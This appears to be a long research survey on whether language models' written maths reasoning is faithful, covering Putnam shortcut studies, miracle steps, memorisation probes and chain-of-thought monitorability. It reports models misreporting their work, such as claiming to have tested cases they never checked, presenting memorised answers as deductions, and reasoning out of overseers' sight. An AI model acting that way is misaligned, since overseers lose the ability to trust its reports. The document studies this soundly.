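The last example comes from Problem B1 of the 1963 Putnam, which asks for the integer a such that x² − x + a divides x¹³ + x + 90. Qwen 72B tried a = 2 and called the two roots of x² − x + 2 roots of unity, which are numbers with some positive integer power equal to 1. This is false because roots of unity have absolute value 1 and these roots have absolute value √2. Qwen then wrote that "testing and verifying" had shown that a = 2 works, though the solution contains no test. The answer is right, but the problem passed the filter for hard-to-guess answers even though a is easy to narrow down. Setting x = 0 and x = 1 shows that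 a divides both 90 and 92, so it must be 1, −1, 2 or −2.

### How often the models took shortcuts

The table gives the reviewed counts, together with the share of solutions that a newer grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, flagged without any human review.

| Model | Right answers | With a shortcut, after review | Rate | Flagged by the newer grader, no review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 | 18.8% | 34.8% |
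| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 | 4.4% | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 | 3.7% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 172 | 2 | 1.2% | 9.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 | 24.4% | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 115 | 1 | 0.9% | 16.5% |

The reviewed rates for the two Qwen models differ from the published ones, which are 8.70% for Qwen 72B and 2.44% for QwQ. The published rates cannot be right, because Qwen 72B had 41 correct answers and QwQ had 115, which would mean 3.6 and 2.8 solutions with shortcuts. The two denominators were probably swapped, since 10/115 is 8.70% and 1/41 is 2.44%. Swapping them back gives the rates in the table. The model names could have been swapped instead, in which case QwQ took the ten shortcuts, but this is less likely because Arcuschin and colleagues comment on the high rate for Qwen 72B, and the newer grader flagged that model most often. Elsewhere the paper lists 51 correct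 answers for Qwen 72B instead of 41, which would make its rate 19.6%.

In each pair, the thinking model had the lower rate. The difference between Claude's two modes is too large to attribute to chance, but DeepSeek's could easily be chance because it is based on five solutions in total. The two models in each pair also solved different sets of problems, so their rates aren't fully comparable.

These rates measure something much narrower than the process error rate. When Mahdavi and colleagues checked DeepSeek-R1's right answers to IMO Shortlist problems, none came with a correct proof, yet only 1.2% of its right answers in the Putnam study contained a shortcut. The two studies used different problems, but they also counted different things. An omitted case, a subtle error or a false side remark makes a step invalid without making it a shortcut, so a low shortcut rate is not evidence that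 a model's proofs are valid.

### What the human review removed

After the author's review, 34 of about 600 solutions (6%) across all six models still counted as having shortcuts. The newer grader flagged 130 (22%). It is a stronger model than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it may have caught some shortcuts that the original grader missed. But no one reviewed its flags, so the 22% cannot be used as a rate of shortcut-taking.

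Arcuschin and colleagues use the second grader to check that their findings don't depend on the first, and report that the two agreed on 98.3% of steps. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds because most steps in a solution are unobjectionable, so two graders who seldom flag anything will agree on nearly all of them. If disagreements fall at random on 1.7% of steps, about one ten-step solution in six contains a disputed step. The ordering of the models is better supported, because the thinking models had fewer flagged solutions under both graders.

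The team concluded that its pipeline needs manual filtering after testing the original grader on published human solutions to IMO problems. The grader flagged 73 of 2,817 steps (2.6%) in those solutions as shortcuts, compared with 28 of 476 steps (5.9%) from Qwen 72B and 62 of 1,261 (4.9%) from a Claude Sonnet model without thinking. If false alarms were equally common in the models' solutions, roughly half of the models' flags would be wrong. The team suspects that the grader made more mistakes on the IMO solutions because they are brief and difficult, which would make the true share lower.

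### The argument from an invalid step to unfaithfulness

Arcuschin and colleagues describe most of their methods as a kind of proof by contradiction. They assume that the written reasoning is how the model reached its answer, then look for evidence that contradicts this assumption.

Looking for a contradiction between a solution's steps and its answer works well when the two give different numbers. If the written calculation gives 22 and the next line gives the answer as 28, the calculation did not produce the 28. A shortcut contains no such conflict, because the illogical step does lead to the written answer, though without justification. There is a contradiction only if we also assume that the model would not have relied on such a bad step.

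The triangle problem shows how that premise can fail. Treating 2 + 4 + 8 + … as −2 is wrong, but someone who did it consistently would calculate 17/21 without knowing the answer in advance. Claude's solution could be an accurate record of an invalid method that happens to work. Similarly, in the matrix problem, a model might sincerely infer that a nonzero block has a nonzero determinant, and this inference often gives the right result.

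The solutions to the 2024 and 1963 problems are stronger evidence because they contain false statements about the work itself as well as about mathematics. Claude wrote that it had examined the constraints, and Qwen 72B wrote that it had tested a = 2, but neither model had a separate trace in which it could have done this. Each may have guessed after one or two trials, but then its solution misreports a guess as an investigation. To tell a shortcut from a mistake, a reader can first look for claims about what the model did, such as "after checking all cases", that the text shows to be unsupported. A false mathematical statement such as "The determinant is therefore nonzero" may be an honest error.

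Even here some doubt remains, because a model does computation that it doesn't write down. It may also have learned phrases such as "after careful examination" from proofs in its training data, where they usually accompany real work.

Some researchers avoid the difficulty by defining unfaithfulness broadly. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a test for detecting unfaithful reasoning, recognises two sources of unfaithfulness: reasoning constructed afterwards to justify an answer the model had already reached, and a break in the causal or logical continuity of the steps. If a logical break counts as unfaithful in itself, every invalid step is unfaithful, and the label no longer indicates where the answer came from.

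Barez and colleagues, who include Arcuschin, classify the Putnam cases as "latent shortcuts", in which a model reaches the answer by an unwritten route such as a memorised pattern. They describe the written reasoning in this category as lossy rather than false, and say that researchers can detect the shortcut only by looking inside the model, because the text may be perfectly coherent. The Putnam cases don't fit that description well, because the team found them by reading the text and selected them because it was illogical. The unwritten route is an inference, since nobody in the study looked inside the models as they solved these problems.

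### Consistent behaviour and internal computation

Arcuschin and colleagues distinguish behavioural faithfulness from what they call cognitive faithfulness. A model is behaviourally faithful if its written reasoning is consistent with its answers across related prompts. Cognitive faithfulness concerns the computation inside the model. They regard behavioural faithfulness as necessary but not sufficient for cognitive faithfulness, and claim to measure only behavioural faithfulness.

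This distinction suits the other half of the paper, on comparison questions. The team gave models 4,834 pairs of questions, in which the second question repeated the first with the items swapped, such as whether one place is south of another. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly from the hemispheres and answered no. For the reversed question, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and answered no again. Each answer looks plausible alone, so the problem is visible only when the two are compared. By the team's criteria, the share of inconsistent pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking to 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The paper notes that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, which would produce inconsistency without any rationalising.

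The shortcut study has no such pairs. The nearest equivalent is the condition that the model rejects the step when shown it again. In the main experiment, the grader was always Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking, so a different model rejected the steps in the DeepSeek and Qwen solutions. Even when the same model writes and grades the solution, its rejection of a step is weak evidence of a shortcut, because students often reject, on rereading, steps that they believed when they wrote them. Arcuschin and colleagues raise the same possibility for models, which may use different internal mechanisms to write and evaluate solutions, and say that they do not prove the models were taking shortcuts rather than making honest mistakes.

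### New problems and discarded solutions

To test whether the shortcuts depended on recalled answers, the team used ten of the twelve problems from the December 2024 Putnam, held after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking attempted each problem five times and also served as the grader. It flagged 17 possible shortcuts, and the reviewing author confirmed 14. The model cannot have used these shortcuts to justify a memorised answer, but it could have used them to justify a guess. For example, the answer to the equation problem, which comes from this set, is easy to guess because n = 1 is the first value anyone would try.

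The test gives no usable rate. The paper reports 91 right solutions, but five attempts at each of ten problems would produce only 50 solutions in total. The 14 confirmed cases may also come from a few problems, since Claude tried each one repeatedly.

The same version of Claude both wrote these solutions and rejected the steps, which Arcuschin and colleagues treat as their key evidence of shortcut-taking. The 14 confirmed cases suggest that Claude could recognise such errors when asked. But if Claude also rejects its ordinary mistakes on rereading, its rejection of a step doesn't show that the step was a shortcut.

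The study also kept only right answers, which makes sense for studying how bad arguments reach them but hides every shortcut that failed. All 34 shortcuts in the main experiment led to right answers because the team had already removed the wrong ones. There is little reason to think that unfaithful reasoning is especially common in right answers. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which measures how far a model's predictions depend on steps other than those its argument cites, found no consistent link between unfaithfulness and correctness across its datasets and models. It did find that models tended to be less certain of answers with more of this unexplained dependence, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. This would be consistent with models falling back on loosely connected steps when they are unsure, though the paper used a different measure and did not look at Putnam shortcuts.

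### Errors that models correct without saying so

Arcuschin and colleagues also looked for what they call restoration errors, in which a model makes a mistake and later uses the correct value without mentioning the change. Their argument by contradiction works best for these errors, because following the written steps would not have produced the answer.

Five models without a thinking stage, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered questions from GSM8K, MATH, and the mathematics and physics parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. A model grader then looked for silent corrections in the solutions with right answers. It flagged at most 0.12% of these solutions on GSM8K and at most 2.14% on any set. In one case, Claude worked out when a film star should leave for a premiere. It first said she should leave 9 minutes before her co-star arrived, then said 21 minutes, and used the 21 to reach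 the right answer without withdrawing the 9.

Some of the examples are less convincing. In a problem about fruit prices, DeepSeek V3 calculated that a banana cost −60 dollars, wrote that the problem must contain an error, and continued with 60. The grader objected to the change, but it was explicit in the solution. The problem mentions only "the difference" between two prices, which most people would take to be positive anyway.

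The clearest case of an unacknowledged shortcut on Putnam problems came from an experimental Gemini model. Asked for the length of one side of a triangle, it calculated 22, then in the next line gave the correct answer, 28, which had appeared nowhere in its solution. The problem dates from 1997, and models had evidently seen it. When researchers gave another Gemini model only the problem's opening words, it correctly supplied the two lengths in the statement and then invented the rest. On a 1963 problem, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking concluded that no suitable integer exists, then gave the correct integer, 2, as its final answer.

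The team checked 59 candidates from the Putnam solutions by hand and judged 9 to be unfaithful. Across all the tests, almost all the silent corrections they found were on problems that could have been in the models' training data, and they found none in a set of recent programming problems. They therefore report a negative result, with no evidence that models silently correct errors through reasoning they leave out, beyond cases where the model had probably memorised the answer. The memorised cases are still unfaithful, because the solution presents a remembered answer as a deduction.

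Later accounts sometimes omit this qualification. Barez and colleagues list silent error correction as a documented failure and say that it appears frequently in multi-step mathematics problems, but the rates of 2% or less in the original study don't support "frequently". Barez and colleagues do agree with the original study in naming memorised knowledge as the cause.

### Criticism and later evidence

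No published criticism appears to address the Putnam shortcuts directly, but two more general objections apply to them.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2026) object to a common experiment in which researchers plant a hint in the prompt and call the model's reasoning unfaithful if the model uses the hint without mentioning it. They argue that the omission does not prove unfaithfulness, and recommend other methods, such as corrupting the reasoning to see what changes. Failing to mention a shortcut in a proof is even weaker evidence of unfaithfulness, because the model may believe the illogical step is valid and so, unlike a model that follows a planted hint, have nothing definite to report.

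The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that it is odd to demand a complete account from a model, since people's explanations of their own decisions also leave out much of what influenced them and nobody expects otherwise. Mathematicians, for example, rarely record how they found a proof. The argument is a fair reply to anyone who calls a solution unfaithful for omitting a guess, but it doesn't excuse a solution that describes a guess as a careful examination. Arcuschin and colleagues cite the post's warning against studying faithfulness in oversimplified settings as a reason for choosing hard problems in their Putnam study.

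No one appears to have repeated the pipeline on 2026 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the old solutions but did not write new ones, so the rates describe models from 2024 and early 2025. A repeat would need harder problems, on which current models still give right answers with bad proofs.

The closest recent parallel is *GRACE* (2026), which tests whether each step in a model's reasoning is faithful to a text supplied with the question. Of the traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the right answer. This figure is not comparable with the Putnam rates, because those are the share of right answers with flawed traces, and because *GRACE* judges steps against the supplied text. Its two examples are familiar, however. In one, the model ignores the text and relies on a memorised fact that happens to agree with the expected answer. In the other, it makes several errors, partly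 notices them and adjusts its conclusion without correcting them.

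## Checking whether the model could reach the answer without the steps

When a proof contains an invalid step, a reader may suspect that the model had the answer before it began to write. One way to check is to ask the model for the answer alone. If it answers correctly with no written reasoning, it did not need the steps. It may still have used them when it wrote the solution, just as someone who knows that 7 × 8 is 56 may add up seven eights to be sure.

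Wrong answers given without written reasoning are also informative. Suppose a model solves a fraction r of a set of problems with written reasoning and a fraction q without it. Then the model needed the writing for at least r − q of the problems, which is (r − q)/r of those it solved with written reasoning. If r is 60% and q is 10%, at least five in six of those right answers depended on the model writing something.

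When a model reaches the right answer only if it writes out a solution, the written argument is not necessarily the reason. A longer solution gives the model more chances to do computation that it doesn't write down, even while it writes an invalid step. Restating the problem may also lead it to recall an answer that it would not give when asked directly.

### Six kinds of flawed solution

Before testing whether a model could reach the answers without the steps, Mang and colleagues classified the ways it reached right answers through bad reasoning. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with an outcome reward and took four of its solutions to each of 170 problems. The problems came from the 2024 AIME, the AMC (the qualifying contest for the AIME), MATH and OlympiadBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a list of flaws, and four annotators with training in advanced mathematics checked the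 solutions and refined the list.

| Kind of flaw | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation applied without checking its conditions | 34 | Rewriting log(x²) as 2 log x without requiring x > 0 |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Finding a probability of 9/20 instead of 7/22, when the problem asks for the numerator plus the denominator |
| Rule inferred from a few cases | 21 | Testing small values and declaring that there are no other solutions |
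| Miracle step | 21 | Writing the correct value after steps that do not produce it |
| Unproved assumption | 18 | Assuming that a function must be linear |
| Error that does not affect the answer | 15 | Rounding too early when the answer needs only one decimal place |

When the team compared human verdicts with Gemini's, the annotators judged 152 of this model's 403 solutions with right answers to be flawed, a process error rate of 38%.

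In 110 of the 131 cases in the table, a reader who follows the written steps, flaws included, can reach the answer. One problem describes a process that reflects a point in the x-axis, moves it up 2 units and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the problem asks where it started. The model mistook each of the three moves for a whole round, so it undid two rounds instead of six. Two rounds return any point to where it was, so undoing two gives the same correct answer as undoing six, (−7, −1). Nothing in this solution suggests that the model had the answer in advance.

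Miracle steps are different, because the written steps do not lead to the answer. In one, the model solves an equation, gets x = −827, and on the next line gives x = 73, which is correct. The numbers match a 2024 AIME problem about 900 residents of a town, all of whom own at least one of four kinds of object. Exactly 437 own two kinds, 234 own three, and the problem asks how many own all four. Adding up the owners of each kind gives 2,024. This total counts people who own two, three or four kinds one, two or three times too often, so

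2,024 − 437 − 2 × 234 − 3x = 900,

and x = 73. The model had written the same equation with 3,600 on the right. Mang and colleagues call its equation completely wrong, but only that one number is. The model may have recalled 73 from a published answer, or it may have solved the correct equation without writing it down.

### Looking for the answer among 64 candidates

To test whether the model had access to such answers, Mang and colleagues asked it for a final answer with no reasoning. They used beam search, which tracks the most probable continuations, to list 64 candidate answers for each problem. The correct answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had written miracle steps and 63% for problems where its solutions had other kinds of flaw.

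One would expect this gap if miracle steps came from answers the model already had. But if the comparison uses the 21 miracle steps in the table, it covers at most 21 problems, and a 20-point gap could be due to chance. Mang and colleagues also do not report how often the correct answer was among the candidates for problems the model solved validly. If that rate were also 80%, the test would mostly measure which problems have answers that are easy to reach.

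Including the correct answer in a list of 64 candidates is also much weaker evidence than giving it as the only answer. A written solution has to give one value, and a model picking at random from 64 candidates, one of them correct, would be right 1.6% of the time. The team published excerpts from the lists for three AIME problems, in which the correct answers come fourth, tenth and eleventh. If those excerpts run from most to least probable, the model's top guess was wrong on all three.

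A model with only weak knowledge of the answer could still produce some miracle steps. It may recognise a number as right once its working has brought it close, even if it could not have named the number at the start. In that case the written steps helped it reach the answer. Lucky guesses are also more likely to turn up when researchers collect several solutions to each problem and study only the right ones. A model that picks the right candidate 5% of the time will produce about 20 right answers in 400 attempts.

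### Recall, guessing and heuristics

Mang and colleagues consider four explanations for their results and favour memorisation. They doubt that the problems were simple enough to solve without reasoning, because the model solves fewer than 20% of competition-level problems in a single attempt even when it reasons. That average is weak evidence about the difficulty of the problems in the comparison, since the model had answered each of them correctly at least once.

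Their argument that the model wasn't guessing blindly is much better. The AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one 6.4% of the time, while the lowest rate on any benchmark was 33%.

A model's guesses can still be informed, however. Mang and colleagues argue that the candidates for each problem spread over a wide range specific to that problem, which suggests relevant knowledge. The published candidates look more like they came from heuristics than from memory. In the problem whose answer is 809, two players take turns removing 1 or 4 tokens from a pile, and the problem asks how many pile sizes up to 2,024 let the second player force a win. Games like this usually follow a repeating pattern, so the answer should be close to a simple fraction of 2,024. The candidates include 1,012 (a half), 675 (a third), 1,350 (two thirds), 506 (a quarter),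 1,518 (three quarters) and 404 (a fifth), each within one of the exact fraction. The correct answer is two fifths of 2,024, rounded down.

The candidates for the problem whose answer is 468 show a similar pattern. The problem gives a triangle's circumradius as 13 and its inradius as 6, and asks for the product of two sides. Of the 13 published candidates, 12 are multiples of 13. Only 76 positive multiples of 13 are below 1,000, so a model that listed 64 of them at random would include the right answer 84% of the time. The model would only have to guess that a number in the question is a factor of the answer, and would not need any memory of the problem.

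Mang and colleagues argue against the heuristic explanation by noting that the correct answer appeared about as often on OlympiadBench, where answers can be formulas, functions or sets of numbers. They argue that a guesser should do worse there because there are many more possible answers, but a guesser's success depends on how many answers are plausible. Their sample of OlympiadBench answers includes 2, 2n − 2 and f(x) = 1/x, which anyone might try early. It also includes mn − ⌊m/2⌋, which would be much better evidence of recall if a model produced it without reasoning.

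The model could have memorised the answers, since the problems and their answers were public before its release. Mang and colleagues describe the link between miracle steps and memorisation as correlational, and say that the other explanations may contribute. Memorisation cannot explain every shortcut, because Arcuschin and colleagues confirmed some on Putnam problems that were newer than the model's training data.

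### Stronger models on 32 selected problems

The model in these experiments is small, so Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of September 2025. They chose 32 problems that the small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Each leading model attempted each problem once, and people read the solutions.

| Model | Right answers | Of these, flawed | Process error rate |
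|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29 | 4 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 8 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 26 | 11 | 42% |
| o4-mini | 25 | 12 | 48% |

The team's choice of problems inflates these rates. If a weak model can reach an answer several times without ever justifying it, the answer is probably easier to find than the proof, and stronger models tend to take the same shortcuts on such problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was only 8% to 10% on the contest problems that Dekoninck and colleagues used, which were not selected this way.

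The rates are also imprecise because there were so few solutions. GPT-5's rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 31%, and o4-mini's from 30% to 67%. The annotators noted that o4-mini often wrote very short solutions, which made its reasoning hard to assess and may have raised its rate. The test shows that strong models of that period sometimes reached right answers by flawed reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often they did so on ordinary problems.

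The examples that Mang and colleagues describe look more like haste than recall. One problem asks how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy (1 + 2a)(2 + 2b)(2a + b) = 32ab. Claude Sonnet 4 found the pair a = 1/2, b = 1 by trial, tried some other values without success, and declared it the only pair. It is, but the proof needs the fact that the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, with equality only when the two numbers are equal. Applying this to each bracket shows that the left side is at least 32ab, with equality only when 2a = 1, 2b = 2 and 2a = b. GPT-5 also got the right answer, but overlooked a case in which it might have been dividing by zero.

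Another problem concerns a triangle of numbers with a 1 at each end of every row after the first, where every other entry is 1 more than the sum of the two entries above it. The task is to find the last digit of the sum of row 2,023. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through the early rows, found that a key quantity was the same for rows 1 and 21, and claimed without proof that the pattern repeats. If that quantity is the last digit of the row's sum, one more observation would have completed the proof. The sum of row n + 1 is twice the sum of row n, plus n − 1, so its last digit depends only on the last digits of n and of the previous sum. Rows 1 and 21 agree in both, so the last digits of the sums must repeat every 20 rows.

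A grader would be right to mark the missing observation as an invalid step. But the solution may accurately describe how the models got the answer, because they could reach it by calculating some rows and assuming the pattern continues.

### Informal guesses on FrontierMath

Mathematicians found a similar habit when they read a stronger model's reasoning traces as well as its write-ups. In *Beyond benchmark scores*, Ho, Denain and Glazer (2025) describe a survey by the research group Epoch AI in which fourteen mathematicians analysed 29 traces by o3-mini-high, the version of OpenAI's o3-mini that reasons for longest. OpenAI supplied the raw traces, whereas users usually see only summaries. The problems came from FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard final-answer problems.

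Of the 29 traces, 13 ended in the right answer. For each of these, the mathematicians rated how far the model had solved the problem as intended and how far it had "cheesed" it, Ho and colleagues' term for essentially guessing the answer without all the intended reasoning. The model cheesed in a substantial minority of the 13, but in most of them it did not cheese at all. If each trace received one rating, at most six of the right answers involved any cheesing.

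In one case the model formed a correct conjecture by informal reasoning and used it to get the right answer without trying to prove it. A mathematician in the survey called the model a "vibes-based inductive reasoner" that runs low-effort experiments to understand a problem. Another observed that it does not try to prove what it discovers. About three quarters of the traces also contained hallucinations, often misremembered terms or formulas.

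These observations support the view that the traces were faithful but not rigorous. In the conjecture example, the trace contains the whole route to the answer, including the guess, so we need not suppose that the model had another source. The mathematicians also found that the model could often bring in the right theorems even when a problem's author had disguised which ones were needed. They rated it at least 3 out of 5 for using relevant results on about 66% of the traces. Ho and colleagues concluded that it was not relying purely on memorisation.

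The survey is weaker evidence than an experiment. Ho and colleagues say they did not prioritize faithfulness, and nobody asked o3-mini-high for answers without steps to the same problems. A trace can describe a plausible guess when the model actually recalled the answer. OpenAI also ran the evaluation and shared only some of the traces, so the 13 right answers may not be typical.

### Decoding an answer before the reasoning starts

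Researchers can also look for an answer inside the model before it has written anything. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso tried this in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (March 2026) with five small open models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families (1.5 billion to 9 billion parameters). They used four tasks in which every question has two possible answers.

At each word, a language model's internal activity consists of long lists of numbers. The team recorded this activity just before the model began to reason. Across 500 training questions, they averaged the activity for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted one average from the other to get w, a direction in the space of possible activity. To predict the model's answer to a new question, they measured how closely its activity lined up with w.

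They scored the predictions by AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" question lines up with w better than a randomly chosen "no" question. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance performance. The table compares these scores with how much written reasoning helped the largest model.

| Task | AUC across the five models | Accuracy of Gemma 2 9B without reasoning | With reasoning |
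|---|---|---|---|
| Does a statement contain an anachronism? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Is a social action acceptable? | 0.99 to 1.00 | 89.8% | 88.6% |
| Is a sentence about sport plausible? | 0.81 to 0.96 | 77.8% | 89.0% |
| Does a conclusion follow from its premises? | 0.69 to 0.88 | 65.4% | 89.6% |

The team could predict answers best on tasks where reasoning barely changed accuracy, and worst on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. On that task, at least 27% of Gemma 2 9B's right answers depended on the written text, by the formula (r − q)/r. The true share is probably much higher, because a model guessing between two options is right half the time.

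Cox and colleagues also replaced the written reasoning with three dots and had the models answer. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed. They take this as evidence that the answers mostly did not depend on the reasoning. But a model that guesses without its reasoning will keep its original answer about half the time, so if 20% of answers change, as many as 40% may have depended on the text.

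The team tested whether w affects the answer or only predicts it by adding multiples of w to the model's activity while the model wrote. This technique, called steering, often reversed the answer, and did so more often than adding a random direction of the same size. Steering also changed the models' reasoning. In one example about sport, a steered model supported its new answer by stating that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In others, the model stated true premises and then drew a conclusion that did not follow from them, much as in a miracle step.

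The steering continued while the model wrote its final answer, so it may have pushed the model directly towards one of the two answers without changing anything the model had settled beforehand. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and say that separating the two effects would take further experiments. They tried only one model that had been trained to reason before answering. They had some success in predicting its answers but could hardly change them by steering.

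None of the four tasks resembles writing a proof. The closest is logical deduction, where the prediction worked least well. Detecting a general impression such as "impossible" may be enough to predict a yes-or-no answer, and Cox and colleagues think that w captures concepts of roughly this kind. Such an impression would not provide a numerical answer such as 809. When a problem begins "prove that", the conclusion is already in the question, so finding it in the model's activity would reveal nothing about how the model found its argument.

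Even on a final-answer problem, an early prediction of the answer would not mean that the later steps have no effect. A mathematician may lean towards an answer from the start and still change their mind if the proof fails. Finding out whether a model would do the same requires checking whether it changes its answer when the steps support a different one.

### What 2026 models solve without visible reasoning

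Newer models can do more without writing their reasoning down. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) and colleagues at OpenAI studied how training affects this ability. The study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, according to the Russian business outlet Инк. One factor is the perplexity of the base model, which is the model before developers train it to answer questions and to reason. The team found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a written trace. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next piece of text, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely options.

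The blogger draganover reached the same conclusion from several sources of evidence in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026). Developers lower perplexity to make models more capable in general, so models tend to gain the ability to solve problems without visible steps as they improve in other ways.

Pachocki and colleagues found that some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. As draganover notes, GPT-6 Astra is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its internal activity through the same layers more than once. It can therefore do more computation before it produces a word, and none of the extra computation appears in the text. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, September 2026) reported that safety researchers had noticed Astra doing less of its reasoning in visible text. In December 2026, the UK AI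 Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

These findings show what models can do, but they don't show that a model ignored the steps it wrote for a particular problem. Pachocki and colleagues call the ability to reason without a written trace an imperfect proxy for how well people can monitor a model.

Improvements in what models can work out without writing steps change how a judge should interpret a test that asks only for the answer. If a small model from 2024 gave the right answer to a hard competition problem without writing any reasoning, it had probably recalled or guessed the answer, because it was unlikely to have worked it out before its first word. A model from late 2026 might have worked it out. A right answer to a published problem, given without steps, is therefore now weak evidence of whether the model remembered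 the answer or computed it.

Changing the numbers in the problem is a better way to tell whether a model is recalling the answer or calculating it without writing the steps. In the AIME problem about the 900 residents, suppose 434 people own exactly two kinds of object instead of 437, and the other given numbers stay the same. The number who own all four kinds then rises from 73 to 74. If a model asked for only the answer to the new version gives 73, it is probably repeating the published answer. If it gives 74, and also gets other altered versions right, it can do the calculation without writing it down.

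## Checking whether changing the steps changes the answer

To find out whether a model relied on the steps it wrote, researchers alter them and see whether the answer changes. Most later studies build on the tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023).

In one problem, 30% of an imaginary population own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The question is what share of the whole population has at least four televisions. The model took 24% of 30% and chose the right option, 7.2%. The researchers then changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%. The model continued from the altered line, got 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The figure in the question was still 24%, so the model had used the altered line instead of going back to the question.

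### Four ways to alter the steps

- Cut the reasoning short and ask for the answer at once. If the answer is the same as before, the model did not need the missing steps to reach it, though it may have needed the ones that remain.
- Replace one step with a mistaken version and let the model continue. If the answer changes, the model probably used that step. If it stays the same, the model may have ignored the step, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.
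- Reword the reasoning without changing its meaning. *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary of these tests, points out that here a changed answer is the warning sign, because it suggests that the model relied on something in the wording that a reader would not see.
- Replace the reasoning with filler, such as rows of dots. If the model does as well with dots as with reasoning, the benefit came from the extra computation and not from anything the steps said.

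None of these tests can show that a solution is faithful. Lanham and colleagues present each one as a way to rule out one kind of failure, because they had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers. A model could use every step it writes and still leave out the consideration that decided its answer.

### What the 2023 tests found

The main model had 175 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from eight test sets, usually after writing about four sentences of reasoning. The table shows four of them. The last two columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where the team cut the reasoning or inserted a mistake.

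| Test set | Accuracy without reasoning | With reasoning | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra word problems) | 28% | 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic questions) | 42% | 43% | 26% | 31% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 12% | 21% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 2% | 7% |

The model depended on its reasoning most in algebra and hardly at all in school science. Tests that only compare accuracy with and without reasoning can miss this dependence. On the LogiQA benchmark, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet cutting it changed about a quarter of the answers.

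Rows of dots did not improve accuracy on any of the sets, and rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so for this model the benefit of reasoning came from the content of the steps. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did, which fits the later finding that more capable models can do more without writing out their reasoning.

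Multiple-choice questions make the test less sensitive. In the television problem, 6% is slightly closer to the correct option, 7.2%, than to 4.67%, the option the model chose. If the model had picked the nearest option, the test would have recorded an unchanged answer even though the model had followed the mistake.

### Copying the last line

A changed answer can also be misleading. Many published solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24", so corrupting the end of the solution also corrupts that line. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) measured this effect by giving models finished solutions to GSM8K problems. For Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open model, corrupting the last third of the solution lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points. When Garcia removed the answer line but kept all the reasoning, the same corruption lowered accuracy by 4 points.

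Garcia also kept the reasoning correct but put a wrong answer in the last line. Models with about 7 billion parameters almost never gave the right answer, although they could have found it in the steps above. The effect shrank as models got larger, and Qwen 2.5-32B copied the wrong answer only about 1% of the time. Studies of small models that corrupt the end of a solution may therefore have measured how often models copy the stated answer. Garcia recommends asking the question with no steps, noting where the solution states its answer, and corrupting each part of the solution in turn.

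Conversely, an unchanged answer after altering one step of a long trace is poor evidence that the step didn't matter. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that removing, rewording or blanking out a single step rarely had a meaningful effect, even when the step was important, because the model could recover the answer from the other steps.

### Word problems that a program can check

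In all these studies, the researchers have to judge whether a step is valid, or assume that it is. Puduppully and colleagues avoided this in September 2026 by using iGSM, a collection of computer-generated word problems. The program that generates each problem records which quantities a solution needs, so it can check a model's trace.

One problem gives four facts:

- Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the intestine).
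- Each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than each manatee has ilea.
- Each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees.
- Each estuary has 2 walruses.

The question is how many organs a salt marsh has. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means that only the remainder on division by 23 counts. The correct trace has five steps:

1. Ilea per manatee: w = 18.
2. Manatees per marsh: A = 3 + w = 21.
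3. Salivary glands per manatee: Q = A = 21.
4. Organs per manatee: m = Q + w = 39, which becomes 16.
5. Organs per marsh: z = A × m = 336, which becomes 14.

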